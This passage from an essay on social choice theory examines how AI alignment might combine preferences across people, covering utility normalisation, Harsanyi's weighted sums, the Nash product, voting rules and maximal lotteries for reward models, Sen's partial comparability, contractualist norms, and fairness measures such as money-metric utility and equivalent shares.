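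The theory narrows the choice of unit. Doubling Ben's scale alone would fail the test, because Ann's scale has to change with it. For a large and varied population, the common units near a given state depend on at most n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of dimensions. Without the requirement of a common unit, the planner could stretch or bend each person's scale separately in infinitely many ways. But the choice of unit still determines how much Ben's gains count, and preferences alone do not settle that choice.

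### Three familiar rules

The same choice of unit explains the difference between three well-known ways of combining preferences among lotteries. Suppose a group will share one of three prizes. Everyone agrees on which is best and which is worst, and Ann and Ben have the following von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

| | Worst prize | Middle prize | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
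| Ben | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

One possible unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the middle one. Each percentage point shifted raises Ann's expected utility by 0.008 and Ben's by 0.002, so the planner has to multiply Ben's scale by four to make the gains equal. Adding the rescaled utilities gives a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi derived. Shifting probability among the prizes in a different way generally gives different weights, which is why Harsanyi's conditions leave the weights open.

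A second unit can be defined by moving probability from the worst prize directly to the best. If utilities are scaled from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best, each percentage point moved raises both expected utilities by 0.01. This unit makes the distance between worst and best the same for everybody, so the planner adds the scaled utilities.

The third unit is an equal percentage increase in the chances of the middle and best prizes, with a matching reduction in the chance of the worst. If both chances rise by 10%, each person's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, also rises by 10%, which adds the same amount to its logarithm. The planner therefore adds the logarithms, which ranks lotteries by the product of these utilities, called the Nash product after John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

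The rules differ when the planner compares the middle prize for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst.

| Common unit | Rule | Chance of the best prize that makes the gamble as good as the middle prize |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to middle | Weighted sum | 32% |
| Worst to best | Range-normalised sum | 50% |
| Equal percentage increase in both better prizes | Nash product | 40% |

Caradonna and Raines show that if a population of expected-utility maximisers is varied enough, every common unit shifts probability in a fixed direction, scales all the chances relative to the worst outcome, or mixes the two. They offer this as a reply to the complaint that Harsanyi had no reason to add von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities rather than some other representation. Most other representations have no common unit.

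The reply gives these utilities a special role, but it doesn't show that they measure welfare. Suppose, as in the standard objection to Harsanyi, that everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Welfare is then the square of this utility, and in a varied population the squares have no common unit. The theory would imply that people's welfare is incomparable even if an all-knowing observer could compare it perfectly.

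### Hausman's zero-one rule

Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 is an old idea that most supporters have defended as fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave a different argument in 1995. He considered the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world satisfies their preferences. On that view, people at the very bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because none of their preferences are satisfied. Anyone who says that Ann is worse off at her bottom than Ben is at his must be using some other idea of welfare, such as how much she suffers. By the same reasoning, people at the top of their rankings are equally well off.

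Hausman concluded that if preferences have a cardinal representation with a top and a bottom, there is only one correct way to compare them between people. This method sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, then compares their positions on that scale. It fails if the scale has no upper or lower limit, because every position is then infinitely far from the missing end.

With this zero-one rule, unlike with a common unit alone, we can compare people's utility levels as well as their gains. Someone at 0.7 counts as better off than someone at 0.5. If the rule were right, it would provide the cardinal full comparability that Roberts' theorem assumes.

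Hausman did not think that the zero-one scale measured welfare well. The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so someone who can imagine great bliss comes out worse off than a less imaginative person with the same life. He argued that anyone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences must accept such results, and that their implausibility is a reason to stop equating the two. The most direct argument for the zero-one scale is therefore also an argument against using preferences to measure welfare.

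### Relative utilitarianism

A planner can scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 without claiming that the numbers show who is better off. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proved that adding von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities scaled in this way is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to the independence axiom, which now allows the planner to consider the intensity of people's preferences.

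*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives a simpler derivation that starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum. If one option is best for Ann and worst for Ben, and another is the reverse, swapping their names turns each option into the other, so an impartial planner must find the two equally good. Moving from the first to the second lowers Ann's utility by her full range and raises Ben's by his, so their weights must be equal once both ranges are scaled to 1. The proof extends this to other decisions by adding such options and requiring that they not change the ranking of the original options when they fall within everyone's existing range.

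This argument treats people's preferences impartially, which is not the same as treating their welfare impartially. If Ann's worst option is a broken leg and Ben's is a dull film, the argument still counts the two options as equally good because it allows their names to be exchanged, although most people would rather spare Ann the broken leg.

Researchers also normalise utilities in different ways. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that computer scientists who study how to divide items usually assume that each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. With ten items, someone who likes them all equally gets 0.1 from each, while someone who wants only one gets 1 from it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a measure close to relative utilitarianism, but sets each person's 0 and 1 using only efficient outcomes, where nobody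 can gain without somebody else losing.

### Equal variance and bargaining

Scaling each person's utilities by their range rewards exaggeration. Suppose Ann's utilities for four options are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. By reporting 1, 0, 0 and 0, she can lower the two middle options without reducing her support for her favourite. Users of an AI system that takes instructions from many people would have the same reason to exaggerate if it scaled their utilities this way.

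Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2013 to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation instead, so that everybody's utilities have the same variance. If the four options are equally likely, Ann's honest report then puts her favourite 2.83 above her least favourite. After the exaggeration the gap is only 2.31, so pushing down the middle options leaves Ann with less influence over the choice between her favourite and her least favourite. William MacAskill defended the same method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. But the variance depends on how likely each option is, so people who disagree about the probabilities will also disagree about the scales.

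Normalised sums can also fail to favour an equal split. If Ann and Ben are dividing £1 and both value money linearly, every division gives the same total, whereas the Nash product is highest when each gets 50p. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents with different goals, likewise argues for bargaining solutions that select an outcome directly.

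But the Nash product depends on what happens if the two sides don't agree. Suppose Ann can destroy £20 of Ben's money if the talks fail. If she receives a share s of the £1, her gain is s and Ben's is 21 − s, because he also keeps his £20. The product s(21 − s) rises until s = 10.5, so it is largest when Ann gets the whole pound. An AI system that used this rule would reward people who can make credible threats, unless its designers chose a fallback outcome that excluded those threats.

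### How another option changes the ranking

Normalised sums also depend on which options are included. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing among x, y and z, and the planner rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Then somebody adds w, which is worth 5 to Ann on her original scale and nothing to Ben.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ben, before | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | |
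| Total, before | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | |
| Ann, after | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, after | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, after | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At first x beats y by 1.4 to 1.0. After w is added, y beats x by 1.0 to 0.6, although neither person has changed their mind about x or y. This violates the independence condition of Roberts' theorem, because if w is on the list throughout and Ann's original utility for it rises from 0 to 5, the ranking of x and y reverses even though everyone's utilities for x and y stay the same.

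A developer who rescales each annotator's ratings over a sample of responses faces the same problem. If the sample happens to include one response that Ann loves, she has less influence over how the other responses are ranked.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* defends this kind of dependence with an example from Pearce. Five children face a choice between x and y. Four of them get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness and dies under x but is cured under y. Four children prefer x and one prefers y, so a planner who looks only at who prefers which option would favour x. If the planner also considers possibilities in which one of the other four dies instead, losing a toy covers very little of the first four children's scales, while the fifth child's loss covers almost the whole range. The planner can therefore use the extra options to judge how much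 is at stake for each child.

The planner must also choose whether to scale utilities over the options currently available, in which case adding w can reverse the ranking, or over everything possible in the setting, in which case w counts whether or not anyone can choose it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives a version of relative utilitarianism for each choice. In both versions, an added or altered option can make a difference only by changing somebody's range. This limits the scope for manipulation but would not have prevented the reversal above.

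Arrow later granted that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons". *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) develops this point. Once w is added, moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 20% of her range and raises Ben's by 60% of his. Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change these percentages, so the planner can compare them without first assuming that utilities are comparable. Baccelli therefore sees dropping independence as a way of admitting comparisons rather than an alternative to making them. He leaves open whether percentages of a range are a sound ethical basis for a decision.

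A planner could avoid the reversal by choosing a fixed unit of the kind that Caradonna and Raines describe. Both Ann and Ben prefer x to z, so let the unit be a shift of probability from z to x. Ann's utilities for x, y and z are then 1, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 1, 2.5 and 0. Y beats x by 2.5 to 2, and adding w makes no difference. The ranking of x and y still depends on how much people like z, so independence fails too. The ranking also depends on the unit. If the unit is instead a shift of probability from z to an even chance of x or y, which both people also welcome, x beats y by 2.57 to 1.43.

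## The view that aggregation should do without full comparisons

In the last example, the planner's choice between x and y depended on which shift of probability served as the unit. Many researchers would rather not pick a unit. Some treat people's feedback as votes, which need no comparison of utilities. Others use only comparisons that hardly anyone would dispute. A third group wants people to negotiate norms for AI systems, so that nobody has to add up preferences.

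### Feedback as votes

Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices already amounts to using a voting rule, the Borda count. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues proposed that developers choose the rule deliberately. In one of their designs, several people rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would judge a response. The AI system then generates many candidate answers and simulates a vote on them by a representative sample of the population.

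The choice of rule matters most when majority preferences are circular. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

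- **Borda count.** With two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- **Instant runoff.** C has the fewest first places and drops out. A then beats B.
- **Ranked Pairs.** This rule discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is A's one-vote win over B. That leaves B above C and C above A, so B wins.

Ranked Pairs violates Arrow's independence condition. If everyone moved C to the bottom without changing how they rank A against B, the cycle would disappear and A would rank above B. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the research that followed Arrow's theorem that a rule for combining rankings must either weaken independence or give some people dictatorial or veto power.

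### Letting chance decide

Maximal lotteries keep independence by choosing at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority votes.

Suppose the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who always proposes A, it loses by 1 vote when it picks B and wins by 7 when it picks C, so its average margin is 7c − b. Against B the average margin is a − 3c, and against C it is 3b − 7a. None of these averages may be negative. The first condition means b is at most 7c, and the other two together mean b is at least 7c. So b = 7c and a = 3c, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. B gets the highest probability because its only defeat is by a single vote. C is the Borda winner, but the lottery picks it only about 9% of the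 time.

This rule gives up Arrow's demand for a consistent social ranking. The group still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the lottery chooses among them despite the cycle. Brandl and Brandt (2017) proved in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that if the ranking may be circular, only one rule treats people alike and satisfies Pareto and independence, and that rule selects maximal lotteries. Independence here means that the group's preference between A and B depends only on how people rank those two. The lottery's probabilities can still depend on C, since A would win every time if C dropped out.

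Brandl and Brandt's proof also requires that each person prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result. Someone who ranks A, B, C must therefore prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, however terrible C is. Brandl and Brandt show that if people instead maximise expected utility, a rule of this kind exists only when everyone sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

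Developers can train a language model towards a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model. The method sets up a game between two versions of the language model, and a version wins when a random person prefers its response to the other's. Developers look for a version that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the basic form of this game leads to the maximal lottery.

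The researchers also tested the idea on a small language model asked to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which three people in five ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. After standard training with a reward model, the model nearly always answered red. After training with a version of Nash learning, it nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the list, standard training also led to blue. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, Nash learning led the model to name each colour about a third of the time, whereas standard training made it settle on green, although the preferences gave no good reason to favour it.

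Random choice worries some voting theorists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes Felsenthal and Machover, who thought that the public should be "consulted, and perhaps educated" before anyone used such a system. This is less of a worry for language models, which already sample their responses at random. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be less fair than varying it.

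A maximal lottery does not give minorities a proportional share. If 51% of people put the same answer first, that answer gets all the probability. Changing the payoffs in the game may not fix this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth payoff learned from pairwise comparisons can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches a chosen spread of answers.

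### Testing reward models

Developers who keep a reward model can also test it against conditions from voting theory. The weakest is unanimity, the Pareto condition applied to scores, which requires the model to score one response above another if everyone prefers it. A reward model can fail this test because it has to score responses that nobody has rated, and so calculates scores from features of the text instead of giving every response its own separate score, which would guarantee that it passes.

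Suppose a reward model scores responses only by their length. Everyone prefers a 100-word response to a 110-word one, and everyone prefers a 300-word response to both. The best fit gives length a positive weight, because the longer response wins two of the three comparisons, and in both it is much longer. The model therefore scores the 110-word response above the 100-word one, although everyone prefers the 100-word one.

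This example is contrived, since length alone cannot represent what these people want. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that Bradley-Terry models and many generalisations of them fail basic tests of this kind. A reward model that adds up weighted features can violate unanimity even when each annotator's own utility is a weighted sum of the same features. Their alternative, which builds on the Copeland rule, respects both unanimous and majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing these requirements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) applies them to AI systems trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter, and argues that unanimity is more realistic there because there are few voters.

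Near-duplicates are another problem, because a language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Under the Borda count, extra paraphrases can change the scores of unrelated answers. Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the developer then has to decide what counts as close. Near-copies can also affect a maximal lottery, although exact copies do not.

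### What votes leave out

Votes do not record how much is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two language models on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other improves the style of the remaining two answers, an improvement worth 0.2 each time, and so wins two of the three prompts. They prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the better model. Their theorem is about a single developer's preferences across prompts, but the same problem arises when combining votes from different people. In the colour experiment, two people in five ranked blue last. If "blue" were medical advice that put those two in danger, red would be the better answer, but a maximal lottery would still choose blue.

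One reply from supporters of voting is that maximal lotteries keep the worst possible loss of total utility about as small as any rule could with the same data. But Halpern and colleagues measure that loss by putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and adding them up, so this defence relies on a common scale.

Another reply is that asking about intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third person pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median removes this incentive because it stays at 6 either way. But the median makes sense only if a 6 means roughly the same thing from everyone, and voters can misreport rankings too.

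The most radical reply is that comparisons of well-being between people are meaningless, so leaving them out loses nothing. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, traces this position to Robbins' followers, some of whom held it. It is hard to believe in the medical case. Most people are surer that a patient's poisoning can be compared with a reader's mild irritation at clumsy prose than they are of any theory of utility.

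### Rough comparisons

In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, suppose Nero gained 10 units of utility and 100,000 other Romans lost 1 unit each. Even if one of Nero's units were worth 1,000 of theirs, the fire would still have done ten times as much harm as good.

Sen generalized this into a method called partial comparability. The planner allows a range of weights on people's utilities, and ranks one state above another only if it has the higher weighted sum under every weighting in the range. Suppose the planner knows that one unit of Ben's utility is worth r units of Ann's, where r is between 1/2 and 2. A policy that changes Ann's utility by a and Ben's by b changes the weighted sum by a + rb. This change is linear in r, so the planner only has to check r = 1/2 and r = 2.

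| Policy | Ann | Ben | Total if r = ½ | Total if r = 2 | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | −2 | +4 | +1 | Better |
| Q | +3 | −2 | +2 | −1 | Not ranked |
| R | +1 | −4 | −1 | −7 | Worse |
| S | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Better |

The Pareto condition alone would settle only S, which hurts nobody. The rough comparison also settles P and R, because Ann's gain is more than twice Ben's loss under P and less than half his loss under R. An exact value of r would settle Q too, but knowing whether r is above or below 1.5 would be enough.

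Pivato extends the idea from comparing gains and losses to comparing how well off people are. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are dying of a haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. But nobody could rank two people in similar circumstances so confidently. Pivato also argues that everyone makes such comparisons about themselves. A person considering therapy or a long education is choosing between future selves with different personalities and tastes. If people can compare those selves, they can probably also compare at least some other people.

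Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, builds a social ranking from such judgments. Pivato starts from a partial ordering of pairs, each consisting of a type of mind and the physical circumstances of the person who has it. The ordering must meet two conditions. For any one type of mind, it must follow the preferences of a person with that mind. And for any two types of mind, whatever the circumstances of the first, there must be some circumstances, perhaps extreme, in which the second would clearly be better off than the first, and some in which the second would clearly be worse off.

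With lotteries added, the partial ordering yields a ranking of outcomes like that of Harsanyi's impartial observer, except that some pairs of outcomes are left unranked. Pivato proves that any social ranking of risky outcomes that meets the theory's axioms must agree with the partial one on every pair the partial one ranks.

### Choices that remain open

Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them as equally good. In the table, Q is not ranked against S, since moving from S to Q means Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 2, and Q is not ranked against doing nothing either. A planner who treated unranked options as equally good could swap S for Q, then Q for doing nothing, which is worse than S. The planner can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one already given up, but still has to choose an option.

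Pivato answers that a complete ranking may be neither possible nor necessary, as Sen and others have argued. Rough comparisons are enough to decide whether to tax the very rich to help the destitute, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions. This argument is convincing for public policy, where one side often has much more at stake than the other. It helps less with feedback on language models, because annotators often choose between two decent answers, and the gains and losses may be too close for rough comparisons to settle.

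How to handle a missing comparison also depends on why it is missing. Pivato says this could be because we don't know who is better off, in which case more evidence could help, or because there is no fact about who is better off.

An AI system that assists one person can hand the open choices back to that person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators usually have to pick a winner even when they find two responses incomparable. They may pick differently on another day, and the system will wrongly treat this as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues want systems to allow for incomparable options and to defer to the human when uncertain about what the human wants. But their model has only one human. If Ann and Ben want different things, somebody still has to decide which of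 them the system should defer to.

### Agreement in place of aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal of alignment, partly on practical grounds. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on all their judgments, weighted equally, may reproduce it. It might be better to choose annotators from the group at risk, who also tend to know more about the harm, or to give copyright holders a veto over the use of their work. A utilitarian could accept these measures as better ways to promote total welfare, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing a voting procedure with the goal it serves.

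Their political objections concern a single powerful AI system that tries to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. Working out the best plan for everybody would be computationally intractable. No company or government able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. These are strong reasons not to build an AI central planner, but weaker reasons for a developer not to average ratings of a chatbot's answers.

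Roberts' theorem assumes that everyone has a complete utility function that can be compared with other people's. This is doubtful, because even one person may be unable to compare two careers or two ways of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept some comparisons between people. If Ann's refusal to wear a mask spares her some discomfort but makes Ben severely ill, they think his preference should count for more. But they argue that such a judgment needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot supply.

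Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. People who would never agree on how to score every outcome might still accept the same rule, and they can debate a short list of principles more easily than the details of a training objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding version, in which developers must be able to justify the norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents legal contracts for AI agents as a way to put this into practice within companies.

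Real negotiations are slow, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems estimate what people would agree to. In a new case with high stakes, the system might consult the people affected or simulate their bargaining. In a familiar one, it could apply a rule that stands in for earlier agreements. One of their formulas tells the system to choose the method with the highest expected value of

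Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C,

where Δuᵢ is what person i gains compared with having no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method.

The formula depends on interpersonal comparisons because it subtracts a method's cost from the product of gains. Doubling Ben's utilities can't change which agreement has the highest product, but it can change which method is better after costs. Suppose one method leads to a product of 10 at a cost of 1, and another to a product of 12 at a cost of 4. The first is better, by 9 to 8. If Ben's utilities double, the second is better, by 20 to 19. Levine and colleagues also let systems use "welfare trade-off ratios", which are weights on each person's welfare, and suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. Equal weights mean little until somebody has chosen the units. Their formula is only one option, though, and they say much of their approach would still work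 without interpersonal comparisons.

### When people do not agree

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several fallbacks for when negotiations fail. AI systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or each group could run its own system where that system would hardly affect anyone else. Where a system could seriously harm outsiders, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. They add that disagreement is a worse problem for utilitarian aggregation, because people are even less likely to agree on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences than on a set of norms.

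That last reply is persuasive as a comparison, but it leaves open what a developer should do in the meantime. If Ann wants an assistant to discuss a topic and Ben wants it to refuse, the assistant has to do one or the other while they argue, and whoever benefits from the default has little reason to compromise. Hypothetical agreements have the same weakness, since what people would accept depends on what they would get without a deal. Separate systems help only when people can live apart. Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several systems with different goals could conflict.

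The appeal to reasonable rejection also requires comparing people. To decide whether Ann may reasonably reject a rule about masks, we have to compare her discomfort with Ben's illness. The comparison doesn't need an exact unit, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Sen's partial comparability as one possible way to make such comparisons.

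## Whether people who receive different goods can share one scale

A planner who compares Ann's discomfort in a mask with Ben's illness has to put two very different things on one scale. Roberts' theorem allows this because each person's utility is defined over whole social states. If state x gives Ann bread and Ben medicine, each has a utility in x, and none of Roberts' conditions depends on which goods they received.

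When people care only about their own share, the domain that Roberts assumed is too large. Economists have mostly solved this formal problem. But the planner must also judge whether Ann is better off with her share than Ben is with his, and that judgment can't be derived from a theorem about domains.

### A smaller domain

Suppose each state gives Ann and Ben some apples and some loaves of bread. If Ann cares only about her own bundle, her utility must be the same in any two states that give her the same bundle. If she always prefers more of both goods, a larger bundle must give her more utility. An unrestricted domain includes utility functions that break both rules, and Roberts' proof relies on such functions. One step gives each person the same utility in two arbitrary states, x and x′, which is impossible if x gives Ann more of both goods than x′.

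*Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) shows that a smaller domain can be enough. The paper starts with sets of three states in which people's utilities can take any values. Here is one such set, with apples listed first and loaves second.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's bundle | (1, 9) | (5, 5) | (9, 1) |
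| Ben's bundle | (8, 2) | (4, 6) | (2, 8) |

None of Ann's bundles has more of both goods than another, so a utility function that rises with both goods can assign them any three numbers. The same is true of Ben's. The usual theorems therefore hold within these three states. To reach other states, Bordes and colleagues build chains of such triples, each sharing two states with the next. They call a domain saturating if these chains connect every pair of states that anybody could rank in more than one way.

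That leaves pairs on which somebody's ranking is fixed, for example because Ann has the same bundle in both states. For each such pair, the domain must include a third state that forms an ordinary pair with each of the two. It must also be possible for everyone's utility in the third state to lie at any chosen fraction of the way between their utilities in the other two. Independence, Pareto and Hammond's pairwise continuity then guarantee a continuous W, as before, and invariance gives W the form in Roberts' theorem. Weymark (1998), in *Welfarism on economic domains*, independently proved the parallel result for d'Aspremont and Gevers' version, in which utilities also settle ties.

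Restricting the domain in this way does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which also holds on many domains of economic preferences. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* surveys the literature on these domains.

Chains of triples don't work when people divide a single cake. Everyone prefers more cake, so only one list of preferences is possible, and there are no three states to which we can assign any utilities we like. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe another approach, due to the economist Robert Pollak, which keeps preferences fixed but allows every way of numbering them. Suppose we want Ann's utilities in three states to be 10, 4 and 7, and Ben's to be 3, 5 and 5. Those numbers are possible if Ann gets 3, 1 and 2 slices and Ben gets 1, 2 and 2. We can obtain any other three lists of utilities in the same way. This approach requires the stronger assumption that only utilities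 matter to the planner's ranking, which on an unrestricted domain would follow from independence and indifference between states with identical utilities.

Somebody might reply that slices are the only measure of utility for which we have hard evidence. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that using only this measure leaves a single utility profile. Independence and invariance link different profiles, so with only one profile, Roberts' theorem no longer restricts how the planner ranks divisions of the cake.

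### Why "more of everything" conflicts with preferences

A natural first rule for comparing people's utility levels is that someone with more of every good is better off. This rule conflicts with people's own preferences whenever those preferences differ.

Suppose Ann's utility from x apples and y loaves is 7x + 9y, and Ben's is 9x + 7y.

| | Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Who has more of both |
|---|---|---|---|
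| First state | (10, 2) | (9, 1) | Ann |
| Second state | (1, 9) | (2, 10) | Ben |

Ann is indifferent between her two bundles, since 70 + 18 and 7 + 81 both equal 88. Ben is indifferent between his, since 81 + 7 and 18 + 70 also equal 88. If we respect these preferences, each is as well off in the second state as in the first. But under the rule, Ann is better off than Ben in the first state and worse off than him in the second, so no utility levels can satisfy both the rule and their preferences.

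The same contradiction arises whenever one of Ann's indifference curves crosses one of Ben's, whatever the numbers. Her curve lies above his on one side of the crossing and below it on the other, so choosing a bundle for each person on each side produces the contradiction.

A planner could keep the rule and override preferences, perhaps by counting items. Ann would then score 12 with 10 apples and 2 loaves, but only 11 with 1 apple and 10 loaves, although she prefers the second bundle. Alternatively, the planner could respect preferences and give up the rule. If the planner takes the utilities at face value, Ann and Ben are equally well off in both states, at 88. Roberts' theorem applies to those numbers, but it would also apply if Ben's were doubled.

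The same conflict affects redistribution. According to one principle, moving goods from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less never makes things worse, provided the giver still has more of everything afterwards. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, finds it natural to value such transfers, but notes that the principle conflicts with Pareto when preferences differ, as Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) showed in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*.

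| Step | Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 2) | (9, 1) | 88 | 88 |
| Ann gives Ben 0.4 loaves | (10, 1.6) | (9, 1.4) | 84.4 | 90.8 |
| Each gets a different bundle they like equally | (1, 8.6) | (2, 10.4) | 84.4 | 90.8 |
| Ben gives Ann 0.4 apples | (1.4, 8.6) | (1.6, 10.4) | 87.2 | 87.2 |

The planner approves of both transfers and has no reason to object to the step between them, because neither person minds it. Yet Ann and Ben both end up worse off than they started. The total amounts of food change, but a social ranking must also cover states with different totals.

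In 2004 the economists Brun and Tungodden found a similar conflict in theories of justice that compare people by their resources or opportunities. Even comparing two people only when one has more on every dimension can contradict the Pareto principle.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy relate these transfer principles to the theory of fair division. One test in that theory is no-envy, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own. The test does not require comparing people's utilities, because Ben judges Ann's bundle by his own preferences. In the first state, he values her bundle at 104 and his own at 88, so he envies her. In the second state, she envies him by the same margin, although neither thinks their own situation has become better or worse. We therefore cannot use envy to determine who is better off either.

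### Measuring against a reference

A planner can avoid the contradiction by measuring everyone's situation against a common reference. Money-metric utility uses reference prices, and a person's score is the smallest amount of money that would buy, at those prices, a bundle they like as much as their own. Egalitarian equivalence, which Pazner and Schmeidler introduced in 1978, uses a reference bundle, such as the group's total supply of goods. A person's score is the share of that bundle they would like as much as what they have.

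Both measures respect preferences, because bundles that Ann likes equally get the same score. Each row of the table therefore applies to both states in which Ann and Ben have a utility of 88.

| Reference | Ann's score | Ben's score | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples £2, loaves £1 | £9.78 | £12.57 | Ben |
| Apples £1, loaves £1 | £9.78 | £9.78 | Neither |
| Apples £1, loaves £2 | £12.57 | £9.78 | Ann |
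| Share of 19 apples and 3 loaves | 0.55 | 0.46 | Ann |
| Share of 3 apples and 19 loaves | 0.46 | 0.55 | Ben |

In the first row, Ann needs 88/9 loaves to match either of her bundles, while Ben needs 88/7 because he cares less about bread. People look worse off when the good they like most is cheap or plentiful in the reference, because they then need less of the reference to match what they have. At these prices, Ben counts as better off even in the first state, where Ann has more of both goods.

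The last two rows use the total supply in each of the two states. If the planner uses each state's own supply for that state, the person with more of both goods always counts as better off. But the scale then differs between the states, so the planner cannot use it to compare Ann's situation in one state with her situation in the other.

D'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem by Fleurbaey and Maniquet that derives the equivalent share from principles of fairness. It applies to economies in which people divide a given supply of goods and care only about their own bundle. The theorem assumes that an equal division is better than any state in which somebody is worse off than under equal division, and that narrowing the gap between two people with the same preferences does no harm. It also assumes Pareto, indifference between states with identical utilities, a form of separability, and consistency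 when the planner copies the whole economy several times. Although utilities are ordinal and not comparable, the planner must rank states by the lowest equivalent share, at least when those lowest shares differ.

The comparisons in this theorem are a by-product of the ranking, and obtaining them requires giving up independence. Suppose the equivalent shares of Ann and Ben are 0.55 and 0.46 in state x, and 0.5 each in state y. The planner chooses y because its lowest share is higher. Now suppose Ben comes to like the reference bundle less, so that his shares rise to 0.6 in x and 0.65 in y. The lowest share is now 0.55 in x and 0.5 in y, so the planner switches to x. Yet Ben still prefers y, and his utilities in x and y may be unchanged. The planner switches only because Ben's view of the reference bundle has changed, even though nobody will receive that bundle.

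Ranking by the lowest share also gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. Piacquadio's method uses a reference but still adds up well-being. The planner chooses a series of ever larger sets of bundles and numbers them. A person's well-being is the number of the set whose best bundle, by their own preferences, is as good as what they have. If each set contains everything a person could buy with a given budget at fixed prices, this number is money-metric utility. If each set contains everything smaller than a given share of a reference bundle, the number is the equivalent share.

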